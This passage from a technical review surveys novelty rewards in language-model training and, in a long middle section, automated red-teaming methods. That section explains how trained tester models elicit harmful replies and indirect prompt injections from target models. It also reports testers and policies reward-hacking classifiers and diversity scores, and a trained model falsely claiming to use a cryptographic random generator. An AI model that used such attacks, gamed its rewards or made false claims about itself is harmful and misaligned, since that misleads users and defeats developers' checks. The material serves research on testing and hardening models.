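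The weight matters again once it no longer cancels. While varying $\gamma$, Hu and colleagues kept ExTra's second component on, which restarts unsolved problems from promising partial solutions. They averaged the scores over six mathematics tests.

| $\gamma$ | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

At $\gamma = 5$ the model does worse than with no bonus, even though only correct answers could receive the bonus. Gating on correctness therefore doesn't make a large novelty reward safe.

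### Leaving out the division

DARLING includes its novelty score in the reward and subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, which would magnify small differences. Li and colleagues chose this because a reward model's scores are noisy, and when the responses in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is noise.

Their chat experiments support this.

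| Reward | Distinct count, with division | Distinct count, without | AlpacaEval, with division | AlpacaEval, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 2.08 | 2.28 | 48.7 | 52.6 |
| Quality × new four-word sequences | 2.79 | 3.59 | 48.5 | 53.8 |
| Quality × classifier (DARLING) | 3.35 | 5.49 | 51.6 | 55.2 |

Removing the division raised the number of distinct answers by 2.14 with DARLING's reward, but by only 0.20 with a reward for quality alone. Most of DARLING's gain in distinct answers therefore requires both the novelty reward and the removal of the division. Adding the same reward to standard GRPO would produce a much smaller gain.

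In mathematics, where a program scores correctness as exactly 0 or 1, Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference. This is consistent with the case for ExTra's order, because a correctness reward has no noise to magnify, whereas embedding distances almost always differ slightly between responses.

### Choosing which pairs to learn from

Some methods do without a combined reward. They build on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one *chosen* and one *rejected*. For a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

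$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ again controls how closely the policy stays to the reference model. Minimising the loss makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often pick the highest-scoring response in a pool as the chosen one and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one.

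Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change only this choice. Their method, DivPO, works as follows for each prompt:

1. Sample a pool of responses and score them with a reward model.
2. Put the responses near the top of the pool's range of scores into a chosen set, and those near the bottom into a rejected set. A setting $\rho$ says how near, as a percentage of the range.
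3. Take the most unusual response from the chosen set and the most ordinary one from the rejected set.

The user decides how to measure "unusual". Lanchantin and colleagues tried low probability under the model, rare words and a language model's judgment.

In the café group, quality runs from 0.05 to 0.9. At $\rho = 25\%$, the chosen set contains every name that scores at least 0.69, including B. DivPO picks B because it differs most from the others in the set, and pairs it with the random string. Ordinary DPO would have picked A or A′. The random string can't be the chosen response, however unusual it is, because its quality is below the threshold.

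However, this gate depends on which responses are in the pool. Once random strings have become rare, a pool might contain A, A, A′ and B. B is now the worst response, so it is in the rejected set at every setting, and DivPO trains against it just as GRPO did. This is less likely with larger pools because they usually contain a response worse than B. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 100 responses per prompt in their story experiments.

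In the first task, models had to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation, in a fixed format. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. The table shows results for 10,000 outputs from each model. DPO and DivPO both sampled fresh responses during training. The last column is the share of distinct values multiplied by the number of valid outputs.

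| Model | Valid outputs | Distinct values, share of valid outputs | Distinct values per attribute, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | 1,100 |
| DPO | 100.0% | 8.5% | 850 |
| DivPO, rare words | 99.8% | 54.1% | 5,400 |

DivPO produced about six times as many distinct values as DPO. But quality was easy to preserve in this task because every output in the right format received the same reward, so DivPO could select among valid outputs by novelty alone. Lanchantin and colleagues also added some pairs of valid and invalid outputs to preserve the format.

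The second task, listing five words for a story with a given title, shows the trade-off better. At $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO's lists were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. When the untrained Llama model turned the lists into full stories, most of the gain in diversity disappeared. Stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and only 6% more than those from the untrained model's own lists. Raising $\rho$ from 1% to 50% increased the number of distinct words from 709 to 921 and lowered the quality score from 0.164 to 0.153, so $\rho$ gives steady control over the balance between diversity and quality.

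### Weighting the pairs

Another approach keeps the preference pairs unchanged but gives some more weight. In *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) measure each training response's *deviation*, or how much it differs from the others for the same prompt. Their diversified DPO multiplies each pair's loss by the deviation of the chosen response. According to VentureBeat, they trained on stories that Reddit users wrote in response to writing prompts.

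The weight can't turn a rejected response into a chosen one. It can still change which response the policy ends up favouring when people disagree. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefer A to B, so that the data contain the pair in both orders. Let $\delta_A$ and $\delta_B$ be the deviations, and let $m$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, with A as the chosen response. Training minimises

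$$-p\,\delta_A \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\delta_B \log \sigma(-m)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$m = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \log \frac{\delta_A}{\delta_B}$$

The first term is what ordinary DPO would learn. Diversified DPO therefore in effect adds the logarithm of novelty to quality. If deviation is the average distance to the other good names, A has a deviation of 0.28 and B has 0.50, so the policy comes to favour B unless at least 65% of raters prefer A.

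The logarithm limits how much a random string can gain from its novelty. Suppose one rater in a hundred picks G over A by mistake. With all four responses in the set, G's deviation is 0.90 and A's is 0.48, so the weighting changes the odds against G from 99 to 1 to about 53 to 1. Under a plain sum with a large weight on novelty, G could win outright. But many datasets contain each pair in only one order, so the balance depends on how the model generalises across similar texts, and the formula is only a rough guide.

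*Creative Preference Optimization* extends the weight to four scores. The weight on a pair becomes

$$\lambda_d \delta + \lambda_n \nu + \lambda_s \xi + \lambda_q \gamma$$

where the scores describe the chosen response, each scaled to between 0 and 1, and the $\lambda$ values say how much each one counts. The first, $\delta$, is the deviation, so setting the other three $\lambda$ values to zero gives diversified DPO. The surprise score $\xi$ rises as the text becomes less probable under a separate 27-billion-parameter model, and the quality score $\gamma$ comes from a reward model.

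The novelty score $\nu$ compares how far apart a text's words are in meaning with the same figure for the other chosen responses. Only the size of the difference counts, so a text that sticks to an unusually narrow set of ideas also scores as novel.

The pairs come from more than 30 tests that psychologists use to measure human creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. At least two people rated each response, and the higher-rated response in each pair is the chosen one. This provides some protection that a novelty reward in GRPO lacks, because a response's novelty counts only if the response wins on human ratings of creativity. In both automatic and human evaluations, the trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than the same models trained with ordinary DPO, and quality remained high.

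Each of these rules can increase variety only in the features its novelty score measures. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) examined two features of stories that word counts and embeddings may miss, the emotional arc and the type of opening. Both still became less varied when researchers trained models with methods designed to preserve diversity.

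## Novelty rewards in automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Developers pay people to write prompts that might draw harmful replies from a language model, then use the results to improve the model. Because this is slow and expensive, developers also train one model to test another. The *tester* writes a prompt, the *target* replies, and a classifier scores how harmful the reply is. That score is the tester's quality reward, so a high-quality prompt is one that draws a harmful reply.

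This reward alone gives a tester no incentive to look for a second weakness once it has found one. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured the effect in three GRPO runs. The tester was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the target was a small Microsoft model that Tava retrained after every second tester update to resist the prompts. By the end, the tester's first prompt worked against the original target for 58% to 85% of forbidden requests, up from at most 4%. The average embedding distance between prompts for the same request fell to 61% to 63% of its starting value.

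Part of that fall comes from longer prompts, which were closer together even before training. Among prompts of similar length, the distance fell to about 70%. The tactics also narrowed. Prompts that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical made up none of the untrained tester's 20 successes but 63% of the 5,616 late in training. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the figures somewhat less certain, but all three runs ended with nearly the same results.

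### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added a novelty reward to this set-up. For a test prompt $x$ and the target's reply $y$, their tester earns

$$R(y) - \text{SelfBLEU}(x) - \text{sim}(x) - \text{gib}(x)$$

Here $R(y)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. Self-BLEU and the embedding similarity $\text{sim}(x)$ compare the prompt with all the tester's earlier prompts. The last term is a separate detector's estimate of the probability that the prompt is gibberish. Each of these terms has a weight of 1. The full objective also includes an entropy bonus with a weight of 0.01 and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001.

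Hong and colleagues used the gibberish penalty only for targets that follow instructions, because they wanted prompts that a user might plausibly write. Rewarding prompts only for provoking toxic replies would not have ensured this, since a meaningless prompt can also provoke one.

The two novelty terms react to repetition at different speeds. BLEU normally counts a run of words as matched if any reference text contains it, so an exact repeat gets the full penalty as soon as one copy is in the memory. The embedding term's stated range of 0 to 1 suggests that it is an average, in which case repeats barely change it. If a prompt's average similarity to 10,000 stored prompts is 0.2, storing 100 copies of it raises that average only to about 0.21.

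The table shows how the reward ranks different kinds of prompt if every score is either 0 or 1.

| Test prompt | Toxicity | Both novelty terms | Gibberish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, natural, works | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New, natural, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New, gibberish, works | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| New, gibberish, fails | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Works, but copies of it fill the memory | 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

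This reward doesn't depend on whether a prompt works, so a new prompt that fails scores higher than an often-repeated one that works. A chatbot trained this way would stop giving its best answers, but a red-teaming model can move on from its best prompts because the developer has already saved them.

Hong and colleagues trained GPT-2, which has only 137 million parameters, as the tester and compared it with four alternatives. Two prompted an untrained tester, one with examples and one without. The third trained the tester with a reward for toxicity alone, and the fourth added a reward for drawing varied replies from the target.

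In the first task, the tester added a few words to the opening of a film review, and the target continued the text. The curious tester drew about as many toxic replies as the other trained testers, but its prompts were much more varied. Against two instruction-following models, it drew more toxic replies than the other testers and also used more varied prompts.

It also drew more varied replies than the tester rewarded for varied replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that the second tester's reward compared replies only within the current batch, so it could elicit old replies again without losing reward. If so, comparing text with earlier batches mattered more than the choice of which text to compare.

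The gap was largest against Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Out of 120,000 attempts, the curious tester produced about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the other trained testers typically produced about 500. But the baseline with the toxicity reward alone varied widely, producing 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs against GPT-3.5. Prompts also counted as different unless they were identical strings, so changing one word was enough.

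Simpler ways to add variety didn't match these results. On the film-review task, a stronger KL penalty made the prompts more varied but less effective, and no setting matched the curious tester on both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 increased variety, but it remained well below the curious tester's. The entropy bonus alone slightly increased the embedding distance but did not improve Self-BLEU. The Self-BLEU reward alone improved both measures, perhaps because it reacts so quickly to repeats.

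### What the classifier called toxic

The best-known result concerns the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which Meta had trained to avoid toxic replies. Meta had reported that a classifier rated none of its replies to a standard set of prompts as toxic. A red-teaming model trained with a novelty reward found 196 prompts that led to replies the same classifier rated as toxic.

The four replies in Hong and colleagues' first table are polite corrections. In one, the model declines to describe playing college football because it "is not a real or possible activity". In another, it says that children can't do anything for their parents. The classifier gave these replies toxicity scores of 51% to 94%. It gave 99% to a reply in the appendix saying that cats can't be friends with people.

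These are bad answers, but few readers would call them toxic. Llama 2's instructions told it to explain when a question makes no sense, and the tester seems to have found questions that trigger such explanations unnecessarily. Some of the 196 finds therefore exploited the classifier, as in other cases of reward hacking. The printed examples don't show how many of the rest were genuine. The gibberish detector also missed at least one printed prompt, which repeats the same three words.

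Hong and colleagues did check for this problem, though with a different classifier and target. They had GPT-4 judge 3,000 replies from each method and reported a precision of 0.71 for their classifier, meaning GPT-4 disagreed with 29% of the classifier's toxic labels.

The problem also affects their comparison with people. Sixteen participants tried 100 prompts against Llama 2, and no reply scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that automatic testing is strong. But people trying to provoke insults have no reason to ask innocent questions about cats, so the automatic tester may have done better partly by finding the classifier's mistakes.

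### Varied goals and repeated attempts

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, move part of the search for variety out of the reward and into a first step, in which a language model writes many different goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking success. For a harmless practice goal, the question might be whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. A second model answers the question, and the probability it gives to "yes" is the reward, which Beutel and colleagues call a *rule-based reward*.

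The tester then makes several attempts at the same goal, five in training and ten in the final test. It sees its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, it also earns a novelty reward:

$$1 - \max_{t < T} \text{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

where $p_T$ is the current prompt and $p_t$ an earlier one. The reference set is therefore short and specific to one goal, and the reward depends on the closest earlier attempt.

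Embeddings mostly reflect topic, which already varies with the goal. To reward new tactics instead, Beutel and colleagues find the directions spanned by the embeddings of all the goals in a batch and remove them from each prompt's embedding. The remainder should reflect how a prompt makes its request more than what it requests.

They multiply the novelty reward by the success reward, so a failed prompt earns little for being unusual. They also include a length penalty in the product, because they found that the tester could raise its diversity by adding arbitrary text. Policies used the same exploit when they added afterwords to mathematics solutions.

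The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo when the aim was to draw out unsafe replies. OpenAI's moderation classifier decided whether each attempt succeeded.

| Tester | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, one example in the prompt | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success reward only | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity rewards of Hong and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
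| Generated goals, no novelty reward | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, novelty reward | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, novelty reward for style | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Giving the tester varied goals increased diversity more than the curiosity rewards did, and adding the novelty reward increased it further but lowered the success rate somewhat. The comparison with curiosity is not quite fair, because the version tested kept only the last ten batches in memory, whereas the original kept everything. The tester could therefore return to old prompts once they were no longer in memory. The curiosity version's success rate also varied widely across its three runs.

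The testers mostly failed to achieve their assigned goals. Based on the yes-or-no questions, testers with a novelty reward achieved the goal 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the tester without one. Half of the success reward came from the moderation classifier, which rewarded any unsafe reply, and the testers learned to elicit unsafe replies regardless of the goal.

A second experiment removed this shortcut. It tested *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the target reads for a user, such as a web page. The yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. The tester with the plain novelty reward succeeded 42% of the time, the one with the style reward 35%, and the one with neither 32%. All three had a diversity of 0.20 or 0.21, close to the untrained tester's 0.23. By this measure, the varied goals accounted for nearly all the diversity.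 The style reward raised the diversity of style from 0.56 to 0.62, but this increase was smaller than the variation between runs.

### A grid of attack types

Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a MAP-Elites grid instead of a novelty reward. The grid has a cell for each combination of harm type and attack style, and the method fills the cells with the most effective prompts it finds. Developers can see from the empty cells where testing has found nothing, which they can't learn from a novelty score. But someone has to choose the categories, as Beutel and colleagues point out, so the grid leaves out any kind of attack that nobody thought of.

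Each new task also needs a new search. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a search with 248 attempts per task as a demanding final test of targets, but they consider such searches too expensive for producing thousands of training examples.

### From new wording to new strategies

Later methods mostly change what the tester's prompts are compared with or what counts as a difference. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) replaces the growing memory with a fixed set of prompts from the untrained tester. The reward rises with a prompt's average embedding distance from that set.

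In one run, this produced more varied successful prompts than even the untrained tester did. The tester succeeded slightly less often on the goals used in training and more often on new goals. In another run, with a different target and three times as many passes through the data, training collapsed and the tester almost stopped succeeding. Padmakumar and colleagues could not explain why and lacked the computing power to investigate. The balance of rewards may have contributed, since in both runs a successful prompt added only 0.2 to the reward, while the distance term had the same weight and a much wider range. The researchers also read the prompts and saw no new features they could credit to the distance term.

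He and colleagues describe a clearer failure in RL-Hammer, an earlier tester for prompt injection. Its developers tried rewarding low word overlap and embedding distance, but found that the tester could earn both rewards with the same trick by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or putting irrelevant text in front.

This matters if the developer plans to train the target on the results. He et al. compared RL-Hammer with PISmith, which uses an entropy bonus to encourage variety. Against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen target, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. They then trained one copy of the target to resist PISmith's successful prompts and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and attacked both with three methods not used in that training. The copy trained on PISmith's prompts did worse, failing on 19 of 40 tasks under the strongest attack, compared with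 11 for the other copy.

In three other comparisons, with another target or another training method, the results differed by only one or two tasks, and one comparison favoured PISmith. The study therefore shows that more successes need not make the target safer, but not that the more successful tester usually gives worse training data.

PIPETTE, the method that He and colleagues propose, pays for new strategies in five steps:

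1. A language model reads each successful prompt and explains, without details of the task, how it diverts the target.
2. An embedding model turns the explanations into vectors.
3. An algorithm called *sparse dictionary learning* finds a small set of basic strategies that can be combined to reproduce those vectors.
4. For a new prompt, a language model rates how fully the closest known strategies explain it, and the method rescales the rating to a score $E$ between 0 and 1.
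5. The tester earns $1 - E$ if the prompt works and nothing if it fails.

Rewording a known strategy should leave $E$ near 1 and earn almost no reward. The method rebuilds its dictionary at regular intervals and keeps the old strategies, so the tester gains little by repeating a strategy or returning to one it had abandoned.

To check coverage, He and colleagues measured how well each tester's strategies explained a separate collection of attacks. RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off at about 0.20 for the Qwen target and 0.35 for a Llama target, while PIPETTE's reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Using separate attacks makes this a better test than measuring variety among the tester's own prompts, but PIPETTE trains on this same score, so the comparison favours it somewhat.

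On one benchmark, 0% to 10% of adaptive attacks succeeded against targets trained with the whole system. The system also includes a new way of training the target, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the novelty reward.

### Varied targets

A developer can also get variety by changing the target. If the target learns to resist a trick, the trick stops earning a reward, which has much the same effect as a memory of past prompts. But one target that keeps learning doesn't seem to be enough, since Tava's tester narrowed even against such a target. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports that updates to the target delay the narrowing, but that testers with and without them end up alike by iteration 24.

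OpenAI trained its tester GPT-Red against many targets, using about as much computing power as for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that early versions with a single target often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Adding targets with different weaknesses encouraged the tester to probe each one. Prompts that had worked on one of nine targets often failed on the other eight, which suggests that the tester had learned different attacks for different targets.

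The reward for prompt injection depends on whether an attack works and follows the rules of the test, so it doesn't reward superficial differences in wording. But if two targets have the same weakness, the tester has no reason to find a second kind of attack, so variety depends on having targets with different weaknesses.

### Why novelty suits testing

Novelty rewards fit red-teaming better than most uses of language models because developers want a collection of prompts that exposes as many weaknesses as possible. A chatbot has to give a good answer every time, but a red-teaming model can still be useful if nine out of ten of its prompts fail and the tenth reveals a new weakness.

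It also matters less if a tester can no longer produce its earlier successful prompts, because the developer stores each one as it appears. Hong and colleagues therefore judge their method on all the prompts generated during training, and He and colleagues train their targets on successful prompts from every stage. Evaluating only the final tester would miss much of what the tester found while training with the novelty reward.

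Failed prompts waste little compute as long as each one needs only a short reply from the target. They waste more when the target is an agent that has to work through a long task before anyone knows whether the attack succeeded. False successes can be worse, because someone has to read them or the developer may train on them. A developer who trained Llama 2 against all 196 finds without reading them would partly be teaching it to avoid harmless remarks about cats and college football.

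## Measured effects on diversity and quality

A chatbot trained with a novelty reward has to vary its answers and keep them good, so researchers measure both diversity and quality. The results depend a good deal on what counts as a different answer and who judges quality.

### How NoveltyBench counts answers

For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 prompts that different people would answer in many ways. They wrote 100 themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa", and used GPT-4o to select the other 1,000 from real conversations with ChatGPT. The model being tested answers each prompt ten times without seeing its earlier answers.

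Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. Zhang and colleagues labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The test uses the classifier to compare each new answer with a random member of each existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The distinct count is the final number of groups.

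The classifier's accuracy on the remaining 100 pairs is 79% in the main text and 71% in the appendix. At either accuracy, errors can add up because each answer goes through several comparisons. If the classifier were wrong at random one time in five, ten equivalent answers would form about 2.0 groups on average, and ten different answers would form only about 5.5. The real errors can't be quite that random, since one model averaged 6.74 groups. Still, the number of groups is more useful for comparing models than for counting different answers.

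The benchmark also has a *utility* score, which combines variety with quality:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1} \cdot \text{new}_i \cdot u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the quality of answer $i$ on a scale from 1 to 10, and $\text{new}_i$ is 1 if the answer starts a new group and 0 otherwise. The patience $p$, set at 0.8, is the chance that a user asks for another answer. Ten different answers of quality 8 have a utility of 8, while one such answer repeated ten times has a utility of 1.8.

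Zhang and colleagues tested twenty models current in early 2025. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.76. Larger models usually repeated themselves more than smaller ones from the same family. The smallest Llama, with a billion parameters, gave the most distinct answers, averaging 6.74, but its utility was 2.81, below GPT-4o's 3.27, which means much of its variety was of little use.

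Eight members of the team also answered the 100 handwritten prompts. Three leading models roughly matched the variety of the team members' answers when each model could see its previous answers and had to give a different one. Telling the models to be original helped very little. A novelty reward is therefore most useful when the answers come from separate conversations, where the model can't see its earlier answers, such as when a thousand people ask for a café name.

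### The Vendi score, pass@k and automatic judges

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure of variety that needs no groups or labels. Put the similarities between $n$ responses into a table $K$ with ones on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These numbers sum to one and describe how evenly the responses spread over independent directions. As *VendiRL* (2025) sets out, the score is the exponential of their entropy:

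$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big)$$

The Vendi score is 1 for identical responses and $n$ for $n$ completely dissimilar ones. With the similarities assumed earlier, the four café responses score 2.7, close to their distinct count of 3. The Vendi score also avoids a fault of the mean distance, which was higher for two unrelated clichés, each given twice, than for four moderately different names. The clichés have a Vendi score of 2.0 and the names 2.9.

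The user chooses the similarity measure for a Vendi score, so a score based on embeddings misses whatever the embeddings miss. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds versions that give more weight to rare items or to duplicates, so two Vendi scores may not measure quite the same thing.

Researchers usually estimate pass@k by drawing more than $k$ answers and calculating how often a random $k$ of them would include a correct one. Li and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@128. A problem that the model solved once in 256 tries scores 0.5, so pass@128 is very sensitive to rare successes.

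The chat experiments used language models to judge quality. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4o to compare answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, and adjusts the results for length. GPT-4o makes similar comparisons in ArenaHard, whose 750 prompts are half creative writing and half difficult mathematics and coding. In EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compares texts written for 32 prompts, and the results are converted into a rating like those used in chess.

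### What DARLING changed in chat

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models with DARLING, which multiplies a response's quality score by the share of other responses to the same prompt that a classifier labels as different from it. The table compares the trained models with the same models before training and after ordinary GRPO.

| Model and training | Distinct count | AlpacaEval, % | ArenaHard creative writing, % | EQ-Bench |
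|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 | 636 |
| 8B, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 | 659 |
| 8B, DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 | 905 |
| 70B, before | 2.95 | 44.6 | 17.7 | 737 |
| 70B, quality only | 2.31 | 73.3 | 89.7 | 1261 |
| 70B, DARLING | 4.26 | 80.4 | 91.2 | 1531 |

Training for quality alone removed about 60% of the smaller model's distinct answers. Training with DARLING left that model only 4% above its starting point, so at this size the method mostly preserved variety that training would otherwise have removed. The larger model started with fewer distinct answers. DARLING raised its count by 44%, but the total was still lower than the smaller model's count before training.

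Li and colleagues measured the untrained 70B model at 2.95, but Zhang and colleagues measured it at 2.49. The difference of 0.46 is about a third of the increase that Li and colleagues attribute to DARLING. The two groups' measurements of the untrained 8B model, 5.24 and 5.28, are much closer.

Raising the sampling temperature also increases variety and takes less compute than training with a novelty reward, so Li and colleagues tested temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. DARLING still gave better combinations of quality and variety than GRPO at both model sizes.

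Some of the added variety comes with worse answers. Before DARLING training, the 70B model chose 53 all four times it was asked to pick a number between 1 and 100. After training it chose 53, 73, 67 and 53, but in three of the answers it claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator. This is almost certainly false, because nothing in the example suggests that the model had access to one. The distinct count doesn't penalise false claims.

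### What DARLING changed in mathematics

Li and colleagues also trained two Qwen models and tested them on four sets of competition problems. DARLING raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 by 3.5 points and its pass@128 by 7.6 compared with GRPO. They report gains of 1.9 and 10.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. However, the scores for each test in their appendix imply a pass@1 gain of 3.9 for the larger model, so the reported 1.9 may be a mistake.

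The next table gives pass@128, in percent, on the largest test and the hardest one.

| Model | Test | Before training | Quality only | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | OlympiadBench, 675 problems | 71.1 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| 4B | HMMT, 30 problems | 27.1 | 26.7 | 39.2 |
| 14B | OlympiadBench, 675 problems | 73.8 | 71.6 | 76.4 |
| 14B | HMMT, 30 problems | 32.8 | 34.4 | 50.4 |

The large gains on HMMT amount to only about four or five problems, so OlympiadBench gives a more reliable estimate of three to five points. Quality-only training slightly lowered pass@128 on OlympiadBench but raised the average over all four tests at both sizes. By this measure, mathematics training narrowed the outputs much less than chat training did, where the distinct count fell sharply.

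### ExTra's gains

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of ExTra's novelty term separately. This term adds a bonus for correct solutions unlike earlier ones. With Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO averaged 47.1% on pass@1 and 66.4% on pass@16 over six mathematics tests. Adding the novelty term alone raised these scores by 4.0 and 4.2 points. The full method, which also restarts failed problems from promising partial solutions, reached 52.0% and 73.2%.

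The average again depends heavily on small tests. On the two AIME tests, which have 30 problems each, the full method solved nine more problems than GRPO within 16 attempts. Those nine problems account for 5.0 of the 6.8 points it gained in average pass@16.

The gains were smaller on Nemotron-1.5B, where the full method raised average pass@1 from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. Hu and colleagues didn't test the novelty term separately on this model.

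The novelty term's gains were nearly equal at one and sixteen attempts, which could happen without more varied responses. A model that learned one reliable method for another 4% of the problems would produce the same result. Hu and colleagues therefore also compared the texts. With the full method, Self-BLEU, which is lower for more varied texts, fell from 82.8 to 80.6. A determinant-based diversity score rose from 4.29 to 4.98, but it used MiniLM embeddings, as did the novelty reward, so the small drop in Self-BLEU is more independent evidence of diversity.

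Calculating novelty with embeddings also slowed training, taking about 200 seconds per training step, compared with about 37 seconds for counting new four-word sequences. Counting sequences came within a point of the embeddings on pass@1 but was five points behind on pass@16.

### Results from other teams

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a competing method called MoDA, provides the closest thing to an independent replication. For comparison, it trained Qwen3-8B with DARLING separately on the kind of chat prompts that Li and colleagues used and on its own mixture of prompts. The results are averages over three random seeds. The Vendi scores below are for NoveltyBench prompts, and the other columns give accuracy in percent.

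| Training | Vendi score | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MMLU (general knowledge) | TruthfulQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.36 | 84.5 | 82.0 | 22.2 | 62.9 |
| DARLING, chat prompts | 3.11 | 77.9 | 55.0 | 43.2 | 62.7 |
| DARLING, mixed prompts | 2.96 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 52.4 | 57.9 |
| MoDA | 4.19 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 57.9 | 73.2 |

DARLING increased variety here too, with a different base model and a measure that doesn't use NoveltyBench's labels. This is good evidence that its effect on diversity isn't just a product of the original classifier. But accuracy fell sharply in mathematics and general knowledge. The average score for the version trained on chat prompts hides these drops because other scores rose.

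The accuracy figures need some caution. In the same study, an untrained Llama model scored 16% on MMLU, where guessing among four options would give 25%. Some of the scores therefore probably depend on whether a model gives its answer in the expected format. A competing team also has less reason to tune DARLING carefully than to tune its own method.

MoDA gives a single model numbered roles, with instructions such as "You are role 3". It rewards each of six responses for its distance from the closest of the other five, but only if the response's quality passes a threshold based on the untrained model's answers. In one demonstration, 100 requests for a shade of blue produced 40 different shades, up from about 18 before training.

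However, general accuracy was measured without the roles and diversity with them, so the two figures describe different ways of using the model. When Qwen3-8B reasoned before answering, MoDA raised the average embedding distance between answers to the same chat prompt from 0.14 to 0.91. Answers to unrelated prompts were about 0.90 apart in the study by Qiu and colleagues, which may have used a different embedding. MoDA's quality score on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.90 to 3.39 in this setting, which suggests that some answers were off topic.

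The developers also trained versions with only part of the reward. With the diversity reward alone, the answers were more varied than with any other version, but accuracy collapsed when the model used its roles. With the quality reward alone, the answers were less varied than the untrained model's given the same role instructions. The instructions therefore can't account for all of MoDA's gain in variety.

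*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) finds that DQO and R1-Zero-Div, two training methods meant to increase diversity, greatly raised entropy without a matching improvement in reasoning. By contrast, *DEI* (2026) reports that DIVER, a method that rewards diversity between whole responses, beat competing methods on both pass@1 and pass@k.

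Human evaluations are rarer. They favoured the models from *Creative Preference Optimization*, but the two evaluations of DQO described earlier disagreed.

### Does novelty improve quality by widening exploration?

Li and colleagues attribute DARLING's quality gains to exploration. A policy that tries more kinds of answers should find more good ones, which training can then reinforce. If this is right, the gains should depend on the novelty reward and not on other changes to the training method.

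The chat results only partly support this. DARLING also omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and that change alone, applied to quality-only training, produced 60% of DARLING's gain on AlpacaEval. On ArenaHard's creative prompts, it raised the score from 61.1% to 68.1%, almost equal to DARLING's 68.8%, so novelty explains little of the gain there.

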